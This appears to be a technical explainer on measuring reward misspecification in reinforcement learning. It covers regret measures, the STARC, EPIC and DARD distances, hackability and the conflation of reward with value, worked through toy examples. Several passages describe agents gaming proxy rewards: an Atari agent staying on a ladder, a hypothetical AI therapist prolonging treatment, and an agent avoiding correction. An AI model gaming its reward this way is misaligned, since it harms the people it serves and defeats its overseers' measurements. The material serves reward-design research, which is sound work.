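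The result limits the return a policy can guarantee across candidate rewards, but its average return can be much higher. A designer who thinks R is 90% likely and −R is 10% likely can expect a normalised return of 0.9 by optimising R, but will get 0 if −R is true. A tester who scores policies by their worst result over several candidate rewards should check whether any two candidates are near opposites, because if they are, every policy will score about half or less.

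### What learning about the reward changes

The proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way whichever reward is true. If the agent can find out which one is true, it can change its behaviour and beat the limit.

Turner considers an extreme case in which a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with the truly optimal one after t steps. If the agent can get back to its starting state in k steps from wherever it is by then, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward is.

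To see why, let n = t + k and let G be the discounted reward the agent earns on its detour, including the trip back. If it switches to the optimal policy once it is back at the start, its total is G + γⁿ max J, a loss of (1 − γⁿ) max J − G. Switching without going back first is at least as good. Repeating the detour forever would earn G / (1 − γⁿ), so min J can't be higher than that. The range is therefore at least max J − G / (1 − γⁿ). The loss is 1 − γⁿ times this bound, so it is at most 1 − γⁿ times the range.

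At γ = 0.99, a correction that takes 20 steps in total limits the regret to 0.18. The limit stays below 0.5 for corrections of up to 68 steps.

This depends on the agent being able to go back. Suppose it must choose between two one-way doors on its first step, and only one of the rooms gives reward under the true reward function. A correction on the second step comes too late. Any deterministic choice scores 0 under one of the two reward functions, and a coin toss again averages one half. Turner also calls his assumption about the supervisor optimistic, since a real agent might avoid correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. Information about the reward is most useful before the first choice the agent can't undo, so a designer should ask people about such choices before training starts.

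### How the scale depends on what the agent can do

Armstrong uses the worst-to-best scale to combine utility functions, which assign values to outcomes. If someone is unsure which of several moral theories is right and adds up the raw utilities, the theory with the largest numbers dominates the total. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of a theory that doubles the value of a world for each extra person in it, which dominates even for someone who thinks the theory is almost certainly false. Armstrong therefore rescales each utility function to run from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best before weighting it. He applies this method to one person's conflicting preferences in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019).

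A reader of that post asked whether "best" meant the best a human could realistically do or the best that unlimited ability could achieve. For someone who wants as much happiness as possible, unlimited ability could mean using the whole universe, while an ordinary person might get a one-in-eight-billion share of it, so the two ranges differ by a factor of about eight billion. For a utility with sharply diminishing returns, they might differ by a factor of only 2 or 100. The choice of definition could therefore completely change how much weight each utility gets.

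Armstrong first replied that either would work, then withdrew this and chose the best and worst that the person could do themselves. The reader objected that an AI would then infer different values for two people who differed only in how capable they were. Armstrong answered that the range is meant to measure how much it matters, according to a given utility, whether the person works for or against it. Everything the person could bring about counts, so the range is huge if they are about to program a powerful AI. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he describes a similar measure, the most that someone with that utility would pay to replace the worst possible decisions with the best.

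His answer explains why the scale depends on capability, but being able to do more is still a strange reason for someone's values to count differently. The problem is less serious when a tester scores policies under one true reward, because the tester doesn't have to weigh one reward against another. But it still affects comparisons between agents. Suppose a clumsy agent can't bring about the outcome worth −100 and can do no worse than 0. The policy that earns 11 then scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the agent later becomes capable of the worst outcome, the same policy scores 0.99, only because the agent can now do more damage. Testers should use the same range for every version of an agent they compare.

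### When one disaster stretches the range

Suppose a warehouse robot's ordinary policies earn between 0 and 100, but one policy burns the warehouse down and earns −1,000,000. If an error in the reward function halves the robot's return from 100 to 50, its normalised return is still 1,000,050 / 1,000,100, or 0.99995, and the error looks harmless. A tester who accepts any loss below a few hundredths of the range would accept this one. That rule is safe only when no such disaster accounts for most of the range.

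A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raised the same worry, that possibilities nobody would ever choose set the scale. Armstrong replied that the scale uses each policy's expected return, which makes the problem smaller than using the worst conceivable outcome would. If the robot can raise the chance of a fire to at most one in a million, the fire adds only about 1 point to the range. His reply doesn't help if the robot could reliably start a fire.

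One remedy is to restrict the class of policies, for instance to those the warehouse's safety systems allow. If that leaves returns between 0 and 100, the faulty reward scores 0.5 and the loss is obvious. The tester must then check separately whether optimising any plausible proxy would lead to a fire, because the restricted score can't show that.

Another option is to report the raw returns beside the normalised ones. From "Output fell from 100 to 50, on a range from −1,000,000 to 100", an engineer can see both the size of the loss and how bad the worst case is. The same commenter suggested fixing the value of one dollar across all theories, which for a single reward function means stating losses in money. That works for the robot if its reward counts parcels with a known price. It gives absurd answers for a reward that has little to do with money, so in that case it is better to report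 the raw return with the score.

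## How to compare two reward functions with their best and worst policies

A normalised return scores one policy under one reward function. To compare two reward functions, a tester can find the best and worst policies under each, then check how well each best policy does under the other reward function. Other methods take less computation and estimate the result from the reward functions alone.

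### Scoring each best policy under the other reward

Skalse and colleagues call their version of this measurement rollout regret, because they estimate returns from simulated episodes, or rollouts. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂, the steps are:

1. Find the best and worst policies under R₁, and the best and worst under R₂.
2. Estimate the returns of both best policies under both rewards, and the return of each worst policy under its own reward.
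3. Take the highest R₁ return, subtract the R₁ return of R₂'s best policy, and divide by R₁'s return range. Do the same with the two rewards swapped.
4. Average the two results.

Suppose Alice's assistant has to choose a single dinner, and its proxy reward differs from the true one:

| Dinner | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 10 | 4 |
| Pasta | 8 | 5 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 3 |

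The proxy's best policy serves pasta, which loses 2 points of true reward out of a range of 10, or 0.2. The true reward's best policy serves vegetables, which loses 1 point of proxy reward out of a range of 2, or 0.5. The average is 0.35.

Skalse and colleagues average the two directions because they are checking distance measures, which give the same value from R₁ to R₂ as from R₂ to R₁. A tester who knows which reward is the true one should report only the optimal-policy regret, 0.2, because the other half of the average is a loss of proxy reward, which doesn't matter.

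Skalse and colleagues compared a random reward with 16 blends leading from it to a second random reward. They describe taking the worst policy from the second random reward, but the formula requires the worst policy under the blend being compared. Anyone who follows the description as written will underestimate the range and may get a regret above 1.

They ran 32 episodes per policy, one from each starting state, and ended each episode once γ^t fell below 0.00001, which takes about 225 steps at their discount rate of 0.95. In an environment with only 32 states, a tester could compute the returns exactly and avoid sampling noise.

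Ties can also change the measured regret. If the proxy gave 5 points to ice cream as well as pasta, both would be optimal under the proxy, and the planning algorithm might return either. The regret would be 0.2 for pasta and 1 for ice cream. To find the worst case, the tester can run a second linear programme that minimises the true return while holding the proxy return at its maximum.

### Worst-case regret

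Optimal-policy regret describes an agent that finds the proxy's best policy. Training often stops before that, because the computing budget runs out or the algorithm gets stuck, and the policy it stops at can be worse for Alice than the proxy's optimum. Worst-case regret covers every place where training might stop:

max of [ J_true(π) − J_true(π′) ] / (max J_true − min J_true), over all π and π′ with J_proxy(π′) ≥ J_proxy(π)

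Suppose the assistant always serves vegetables, which gives a proxy return of 4 and a true return of 10. It then switches to tossing a coin between pasta and ice cream. Its proxy return stays at 4, but its true return falls to 4. This loss is 0.6 of the range, three times the optimal-policy regret, and no other pair of policies gives a larger one. If the coin slightly favoured pasta, the proxy return would rise a little, and an engineer watching only the proxy would think that training was going well.

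Worst-case regret is never smaller than optimal-policy regret, because moving from the true best policy to the proxy's best policy is one of the moves it considers. In a small environment, one linear programme finds it. The unknowns are two sets of occupancy shares, d for the old policy and d′ for the new one:

maximise Σ (d − d′) R_true

subject to Σ (d′ − d) R_proxy ≥ 0

Both d and d′ must also satisfy the usual constraint on the time an agent spends in each state. Dividing the answer by (1 − γ) and then by the true return range gives the worst-case regret.

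### Measuring the distance without finding any policy

In a large environment, finding the four extreme policies takes four training runs that each need a lot of compute, and any run may fail to find the best or worst policy. A distance between reward functions avoids these runs by comparing the rewards directly. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of such distances. They are all computed in the same three steps, which the dinner example can show.

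The first step is to standardise each reward to remove potential shaping and redistribution. The usual method is the one already described, which compares each action with a fixed policy and which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling (VAL). A fixed policy that picks a dinner at random averages 6 under the true reward and 4 under the proxy. Subtracting these averages gives (4, 2, −6) for the true reward and (0, 1, −1) for the proxy.

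The second step divides each result by its size, so that multiplying a reward by 10 makes no difference. One common measure of size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The norm is 7.48 here for the true reward and 1.41 for the proxy, so the rewards become (0.53, 0.27, −0.80) and (0, 0.71, −0.71).

The third step is to measure the gap between the two standardised rewards. Using the L2 norm again, the gap is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 2, or 0.35 when halved to a scale from 0 to 1. This corresponds to an angle of 41°, where 0° means identical rankings and 180° means opposite ones.

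A tester may choose a different norm for the second or third step. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, gives a gap of 0.67 instead of 0.70. The return range is also a valid measure of size for the second step. Each version has its own scale, so a distance means little unless the tester says which version produced it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d has two properties. It is sound, meaning that some constant U satisfies

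worst-case regret ≤ U × d

for every pair of rewards. It is also complete, meaning that some positive constant L satisfies

worst-case regret ≥ L × d

A sound distance between two reward functions is small only if the possible loss is small, and a complete distance is large only if some change of policy could cause a large loss. Any two distances with both properties agree to within a constant factor, so there is little reason to expect a fundamentally better one.

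The constants depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, and the theorems don't give useful values for them. In the proof of soundness, U has several factors, one of which is 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. If U were 100, a distance of 0.05 would guarantee only that the regret is at most 5, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. A tester who needs a figure for the regret still has to calculate it from the policies.

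A large distance also doesn't mean that the proxy's best policy is bad. Suppose a different proxy gave 10 to vegetables, 0 to pasta and 8 to ice cream. Its best policy serves vegetables, so the optimal-policy regret is zero. Its halved L2 distance from the true reward is still 0.76, because it ranks ice cream above pasta and the true reward does the opposite. Completeness guarantees only that some pair of policies would reveal the disagreement.

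### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC standardises a reward by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. The added averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over random transitions and reports √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 to 1.

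EPIC doesn't use the transition function, so a tester can calculate it before knowing where the agent will work. But it gives weight to transitions that can never happen. Suppose two rewards are exact opposites on every transition an agent can make, with values between −1 and 1, but both give 1,000 for a jump between rooms that the walls make impossible. The shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the rewards is close to zero, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse and colleagues use a more general version of this construction to prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

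The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that EPIC gives an upper limit on the performance gap between the two rewards' policies. This limit exists, but it grows with the size of the rewards, including the unreachable reward of 1,000, so it may be far larger than the return range.

EPIC can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose one action sometimes leads to a hall and sometimes to a kitchen. One reward function gives 1 when the action leads to the hall and 0.1 when it leads to the kitchen. The other swaps these values, and both give 0 for everything else. Both rank policies by the discounted number of times they take that action, so the rankings are the same, yet EPIC reports a positive distance.

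Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in 2022 to account for where actions lead. Its formula looks like EPIC's, but it draws next states from the transition function. In one term, R(S′, A, S″), S″ may be impossible to reach from S′, because DARD draws S′ from the states that can follow s and S″ from the states that can follow s′. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed loop, where actions have no effect and both rewards are 0 on every possible step. All policies tie under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive because the rewards differ on steps that never occur. DARD also has no proven limit on regret.

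*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on DARD with a distance called SRRD, for cases where the tester has only a sparse sample of transitions. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD is unaffected by potential shaping.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they used the blends to include pairs that were close together. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with rollout regret.

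| Distance, with L2 norms | Uses the transition function | Limits worst-case regret | Is zero whenever the rankings match | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | No | No | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | Not proven | No | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | Yes, through samples | Yes | Yes | 0.856 |

Switching STARC-VAL to the L1 norm raised its correlation with regret to 0.873, but the best linear fit still leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

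Some of the three steps mattered much more than others. With L2 norms but no standardising, the correlation was 0.618. With VAL but no normalising, it was only 0.146, because the sizes of the rewards then outweighed everything else. The choice of norm mattered most for the older methods. EPIC's score ranged from 0.052 to 0.830 depending on the combination of norms, and DARD's best score was 0.861. Much of STARC-VAL's lead over DARD therefore disappears if each method uses its best norms, although STARC-VAL was more reliable across the whole set and never fell below 0.70 once the rewards were normalised.

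This experiment computed regret for optimal policies only, so it doesn't directly test how well a distance predicts worst-case regret, which is what the theorems are about. The rewards were also random numbers, while human mistakes tend to have more structure. The experiment didn't try the return range as the measure of size in the second step.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to move its fingertip to a target. The number of possible positions is infinite, so Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values that VAL needs and sampled random transitions for the rest. They compared the original reward with four others, on the scale from 0 to 2:

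| Compared reward | Estimated distance | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original plus potential shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Original plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | Fairly small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Original with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The distances are in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. This may be because noise in both estimates makes any two rewards look less related than they are, which pulls every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the method adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase the total. This is less likely because it can't explain why the reversed reward came out below 2.

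Tests that use this method in a large environment should include a shaped copy and a reversed copy of the true reward as controls. If a copy that should score 0 scores 0.90 instead, a learned reward that scores 1.0 may be nearly perfect.

### Rewards learned from data

Many proxy rewards are inferred from data, and a small modelling mistake can put them a large distance from the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, which requires a model of how people choose actions given what they want. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes better actions more often and a parameter sets how reliably they do so. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance to measure how far a mistake in the model can shift the inferred reward.

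Some mistakes are harmless. For example, if the algorithm makes a wrong assumption about how reliably Alice picks the better option, the reward it infers still ranks all policies correctly.

A mistake about her discount rate is much more serious. Suppose Alice discounts at 0.99 but the algorithm assumes 0.98. It can add 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its inferred reward without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it can't rule out the addition by observing Alice. But at her real discount rate, the addition equals 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is harmless shaping, minus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ reaches 100,000 in some states, that last term can change the reward by 1,000 per step and outweigh everything Alice cares about.

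Skalse and Abate prove that with even a slight error in the discount rate, no halved distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, though their formula gives an angle of 60°. The result covers all models that are unaffected by potential shaping, including Boltzmann rationality, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They prove a matching result for errors about where actions lead.

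Small errors in the observed behaviour can also produce a large distance. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream 51% of the time, but a small sample shows 49%. The inferred preference flips, and the distance between the two inferred rewards is the largest possible. This may matter little in practice, because someone who chooses 51 to 49 hardly cares which dinner she gets. A distance that ignores the size of the rewards doesn't reflect this.

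These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and an algorithm biased toward small rewards would probably never infer one with Φ at 100,000. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of possible rewards for this reason, but the set must still include the true reward. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so a tester should repeat the inference with several plausible rates and cross-evaluate the resulting rewards.

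Directly checking a learned reward against held-out data has a different weakness, because the average error can be small even when the reward is badly wrong about the outcomes an optimised policy chooses. Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 dinners, 10 of them curry, and rates every dinner correctly except curry, which it overrates by 20 points. Its average error is 0.02, and a random test set will probably give a similar figure. If curry becomes the model's top-rated dinner, an assistant optimised for that reward will serve it every night, and the average error will be 20 points.

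In general, if a policy spends at most C times as large a share of its time on any state-action pair as the data does, the reward model's average error under that policy is at most C times its average error on the data. Here C is 1,000, because curry makes up 0.1% of dinners in the data and all of them under the policy. Low error on the data therefore ensures low regret only if C times that error is also low. Optimisation tends to raise C by favouring whatever the model overrates. Skalse and colleagues make this objection to test sets when they argue for distances. A STARC distance covers rare transitions as well as common ones, but computing it requires knowing the true reward for them.

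### Why two rewards almost always disagree somewhere

A simple proxy that leaves out some detail can mislead unless it meets strict conditions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. They prove that if an agent may use any policy, two rewards are not hackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them ranks all policies equal.

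Their simplest proof uses the best and worst policies. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two by choosing between them at random at the start of each episode, and the mixture has the same normalised return under both rewards. Suppose another policy has a normalised return of 0.8 under one reward and 0.5 under the other. It scores higher than a mixture that scores 0.65 under both by the first reward and lower by the second, so the rewards disagree. Rewards that never disagree must therefore give every policy the same normalised return, which means they rank policies identically.

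For example, suppose a proxy gives 10 to vegetables, 5 to pasta and 0 to ice cream. This puts the three dinners in the right order. But under the true reward, pasta is worth 8, which is better than a gamble with a 65% chance of vegetables and a 35% chance of ice cream. Under the proxy, the gamble is better, because it is worth 6.5 and pasta is worth 5.

This proof requires policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues extend the result to ordinary policies, which depend only on the current state. The result holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic.

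Useful simplifications exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. The paper describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot must either clean a room or not, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never contradicts the true reward. If the robot can also clean the attic half the time, that policy scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen under the proxy, but lower under the true reward.

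A proxy that rewards only the attic fails even without randomness, because it gives a higher return for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together. Leaving out one room was safe because the omitted room was worth no more than any room the proxy included.

### Whether worst-case regret is too strict

If nearly all proxies are hackable, calling one hackable provides little information. Skalse, Howe and colleagues say their definition may be too strict. It counts every disagreement, including cases where a behaviour with a low proxy return would have a high true return. An agent learning to wash dishes won't discover a solution to climate change, so a proxy that doesn't reward one does no harm. They suggest ignoring disagreements where the loss is below some threshold. Worst-case regret largely achieves this, since it measures the size of the largest loss, not just whether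 one exists.

It still covers every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the hackability definition to only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. This tests whether fully optimising the proxy would leave people worse off than the reference policy does. For the assistant, the answer depends on the reference policy. Always serving pasta is better than choosing at random, which earns 6, but worse than always serving vegetables. The test also ignores any policies between the reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy.

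Karwowski and colleagues study how the true return changes during training, which they model as a path through the polytope of occupancy measures that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Suppose the assistant starts by choosing each dinner a third of the time. The fastest way to raise the proxy return is to replace ice cream with pasta, which raises the true return from 6 to 8.67. Once the assistant has stopped choosing ice cream, the path has reached an edge of the polytope and has to turn. The only way to raise the proxy return further is to replace vegetables with pasta, which lowers the true return to 8.

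The same thing happens in larger problems. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90° and the agent starts by taking every action some of the time, the true return always rises at first. It can start to fall only when the path reaches a boundary and turns. Each turn reduces the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour, and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

In the example, the fall after the peak is 0.07 of the range, far below the worst-case regret of 0.6. Training from a random start never switches the policy from vegetables to a coin toss between pasta and ice cream. But if the assistant first learned by copying someone who always serves vegetables, it starts at a corner of the polytope, and the true return falls from the first step, by 0.2 in total. The true return therefore may not rise early in training if the agent already behaves well at the start.

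One reason to keep the strict measure is that real algorithms don't always follow the smooth path that Karwowski and colleagues assume. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel once its optimiser improved, and moved so much faster that it broke the simulator. Nobody could have predicted that behaviour by extending the earlier training path, but a limit that covers all pairs of policies would have covered it.

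It makes sense to calculate worst-case regret first. If it is low, the tester can stop, because no training path can do much harm. If it is high, the tester should estimate the true return at several points along a realistic training path, beginning with the policy that training will start from.

Karwowski and colleagues also offer an intermediate method, which assumes only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. For each proposed policy change, the tester divides the gain in proxy return by the distance between the old and new occupancy measures. If the result is below sin θ times the largest gain per unit distance possible in any direction, the change would lower the return under some reward function within that angle of the proxy, so the tester stops training.

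For the assistant that starts at random, the steepest gain is 1.41 and θ is 41°, so the threshold is 0.93. Replacing ice cream with pasta gains 1.41 per unit of change, and replacing vegetables with pasta gains 0.71. The rule allows only the first change, so the true return stays at 8.67. If the tester had wrongly believed θ was below 30°, the rule would have allowed both.

In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping by this rule prevented every fall in true return. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as the return might fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even though it would still be rising under most of the others. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Somebody has to judge the true reward on a sample of transitions to estimate θ, so an engineer who can collect more of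 those judgements can usually train for longer.

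## A worked test: a small reward error that selects the worst policy

Marklund and colleagues also describe an environment with only three states, small enough to test by hand. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. If it chooses to move, it reaches a middle state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the middle state takes it to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the common or middle state indefinitely. The agent loses 1 point for each step in the middle state and gains M points for each visit to the goal.

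Suppose ε = 1/15 and M = 20. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. A lap averages 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, so the long-run average is 19/17, or about 1.12 points per step. No policy does better. The worst policy moves to the middle state and stays there, averaging −1 point per step. The return range is therefore 36/17, or about 2.12.

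Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress towards the goal and writes a proxy that gives x points for each step in the middle state instead of −1. The proxy matches the true reward in the other two states.

| Policy | True return | Normalised true return | Proxy return at x = 1 | Proxy return at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/17 ≈ 1.12 | 1 | 21/17 ≈ 1.24 | 21.5/17 ≈ 1.26 |
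| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

These three policies are the corners of the polytope, so every other policy's return is a weighted average of theirs.

### The threshold

A lap earns x + 20 points of proxy reward in 17 steps, while staying in the middle state for the same 17 steps earns 17x. Staying is therefore better under the proxy when 16x > 20, or x > 1.25. As x rises past 1.25, the proxy's optimal policy switches directly from the policy that maximises true return to the one that minimises it.

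For other values of ε and M, the threshold is

x = εM / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, a lap takes 102 steps and the threshold falls to 20/101, or about 0.2. The goal is still worth 20 points, but the agent reaches it so rarely that earning a fifth of a point per step is worth more.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with x = M/20, for which the proxy selects the worst policy only if ε is below 1/19. Combining this with the ε = 1/15 in the paper's diagrams gives x = 1, and the proxy still selects the right policy.

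Discounting raises the threshold because it gives less weight to the long wait after the goal. With ε = 1/15, the threshold is 1.43 at γ = 0.99 and 3.0 at γ = 0.9. A tester who uses a lower γ than the real training run could therefore miss the failure.

### What each measure reports

The next table gives the regret measures for several values of x. "Reverse regret" is optimal-policy regret with the two rewards swapped. Skalse and colleagues use the average of the two regrets.

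| x | Optimal-policy regret | Reverse regret | Average | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1 |

At x = 1.5, the proxy selects the worst possible policy, so the optimal-policy regret is 1. The true optimal policy earns 1.26 under the proxy, compared with the proxy's maximum of 1.5, a loss of only 0.16 of the proxy's range. Averaging the two losses gives 0.58, which would suggest a mediocre proxy even though optimising it produces the worst policy.

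At x = 1, the optimal-policy regret is 0, but the worst-case regret is 0.90. Two policies show why. The first chooses to move in the common state only 15 times out of 19, so its laps take 21 steps. It earns 19/21 ≈ 0.90 under the true reward and 21/21 = 1 under the proxy. The second stays in the middle state, which also earns 1 under the proxy but −1 under the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the true return by 40/21, or 0.90 of the range, without changing the proxy return.

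This could easily happen in training. At x = 1, an agent in the middle state earns one point per step, and if it leaves, it must wait a long time after reaching the goal before it can earn more. Training might stall there, with a proxy return at 81% of the maximum. An engineer might accept that, although the true return is the lowest possible. A tester who calculated only the optimal-policy regret would have reported no problem.

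The angle between the two rewards is also small. After subtracting each reward's mean over the three states, the angle is 5.6° at the threshold and 2.9° with ε = 0.01.

### Treating a means as an end

The middle state is useful only because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues call it an instrumental goal, as opposed to the terminal goal that people actually want. Their theorems concern proxies that conflate these goals by mixing a state's reward with its value.

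The value of a state, V*(s), is how much more total reward the agent expects from that state under the optimal policy than it would get by earning the long-run average at every step. If the common state's value is set to 0, the middle state's value is 16.76, because starting there skips 15 steps of waiting, each worth the average of 1.12 points. The goal's value is 18.88, because it gives 20 points in one step, which is 18.88 more than the average. The rewards of the middle state and the goal differ by 21 points, but their values differ by only 2.12.

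A proxy R̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from positive scaling and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)R + βV*

where β is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, the proxy selects the worst policy once β exceeds 0.126. At that point it gives 1.24 to the middle state and 19.86 to the goal, so it looks almost right. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a β of just over 0.011 is enough.

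Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any degree of conflation β₀, however small, every proxy that conflates to at least that degree selects a policy with an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε < β₀/3 and M > 9/β₀², but these conditions are stricter than necessary. For β₀ = 0.126 they require M to be above 560, but the calculation above shows that the failure already happens near that degree when M = 20.

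Two further theorems explain how a learned reward could end up this way. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and prefer the step that leads somewhere more valuable. A common learning method assumes that they are judging only the rewards in the clips they see. Theorem 2 shows that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, this method learns the value function and mistakes it for the reward. Theorem 3 shows that in the three-state environment the resulting proxy selects the worst policy whenever

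M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/15, this means any M above 1.08, which covers nearly every case where the goal is worth reaching. In the example with M = 20, staying in the middle state earns 16.76 per step under the learned reward, while always moving earns 2.10.

With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value instead. That should help, but Theorem 1 implies that even a small share of value can be enough to select the worst policy. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and to learn both reward and value from their choices. This requires varied clips, because if both clips in a comparison are single steps from the same state, the starting state's reward cancels out and the choice depends only on value.

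Using value in a reward function isn't always harmful. Potential shaping could give the agent V*(s′) − V*(s) on each step, which rewards it for reaching the middle state but not for staying there. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that using the exact advantage function as a reward preserves the optimal policy. The advantage function measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the example, it gives 0 for moving and −2.12 for each step spent in the middle. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents often did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

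### When other environments have the same weakness

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this kind of error:

- Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing the example shows why both properties matter. With ε = 0.5, the agent reaches the goal every four steps on average, and the threshold rises from 1.25 to 6.67, so a modest error no longer changes the policy. If ε stays at 1/15 but a step in the middle state has a true reward of +1, a proxy of 1.5 still makes the agent stay there, but the regret falls from 1 to 0.19.

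The paper's clearest case from a real experiment comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Reaching the goal ends the level, so the agent can do it only once, but it can keep collecting the learned reward for as long as it stands on the ladder.

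A hypothetical case in the paper is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually extends the time. If a learned reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient.

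These cases make the mechanism plausible, but the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder case shows that an agent can get stuck pursuing a means, but not that a slight error in the reward was enough to cause it.

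### Why optimal policies jump

The sudden change at x = 1.25 is an instance of a more general result. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if two or more actions, but only finitely many, tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make any one of them the only best action. The proof raises the long-run value of the chosen action by a small amount δ, then works backwards to find a reward function that produces exactly the resulting values. No single reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)δ.

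A policy that always picks one of the tied actions can therefore switch completely to another after a tiny change in the reward. If the policy instead chooses at random among m tied actions, the same change can still shift (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten. If each state has a single best action, and still does after any small change to the reward, the optimal policy changes continuously.

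Xu argues that ties are common in language models because many different answers can earn the same reward. One experiment in the paper trained a large multimodal model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model caused large changes in scores on several safety and values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data without changing the reward models.

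These results show that training was sensitive, but they are weaker evidence of a jump, because a steep but continuous change could look the same when only two versions are compared. To tell them apart, a tester would need to train on a series of ever smaller modifications, with repeated runs to measure training noise. Xu makes a similar concession about another team's data-mixture experiments, where it isn't clear whether the effective reward changed only slightly.

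The paper also shows that a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, removes the jumps. If α is the weight on the bonus, a reward change of size ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ shifts at most

‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ / (2α(1 − γ))

of the probability in any state. The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference at any state-action pair. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the limit is 500 times the size of the change, so it guarantees something only for changes below 0.002. The bonus also costs some return, because the agent sometimes takes actions it knows are worse. And a smooth change can still be a bad one, since a proxy that pays enough for the middle state will draw the agent there gradually instead of suddenly.

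### How much a jump can cost

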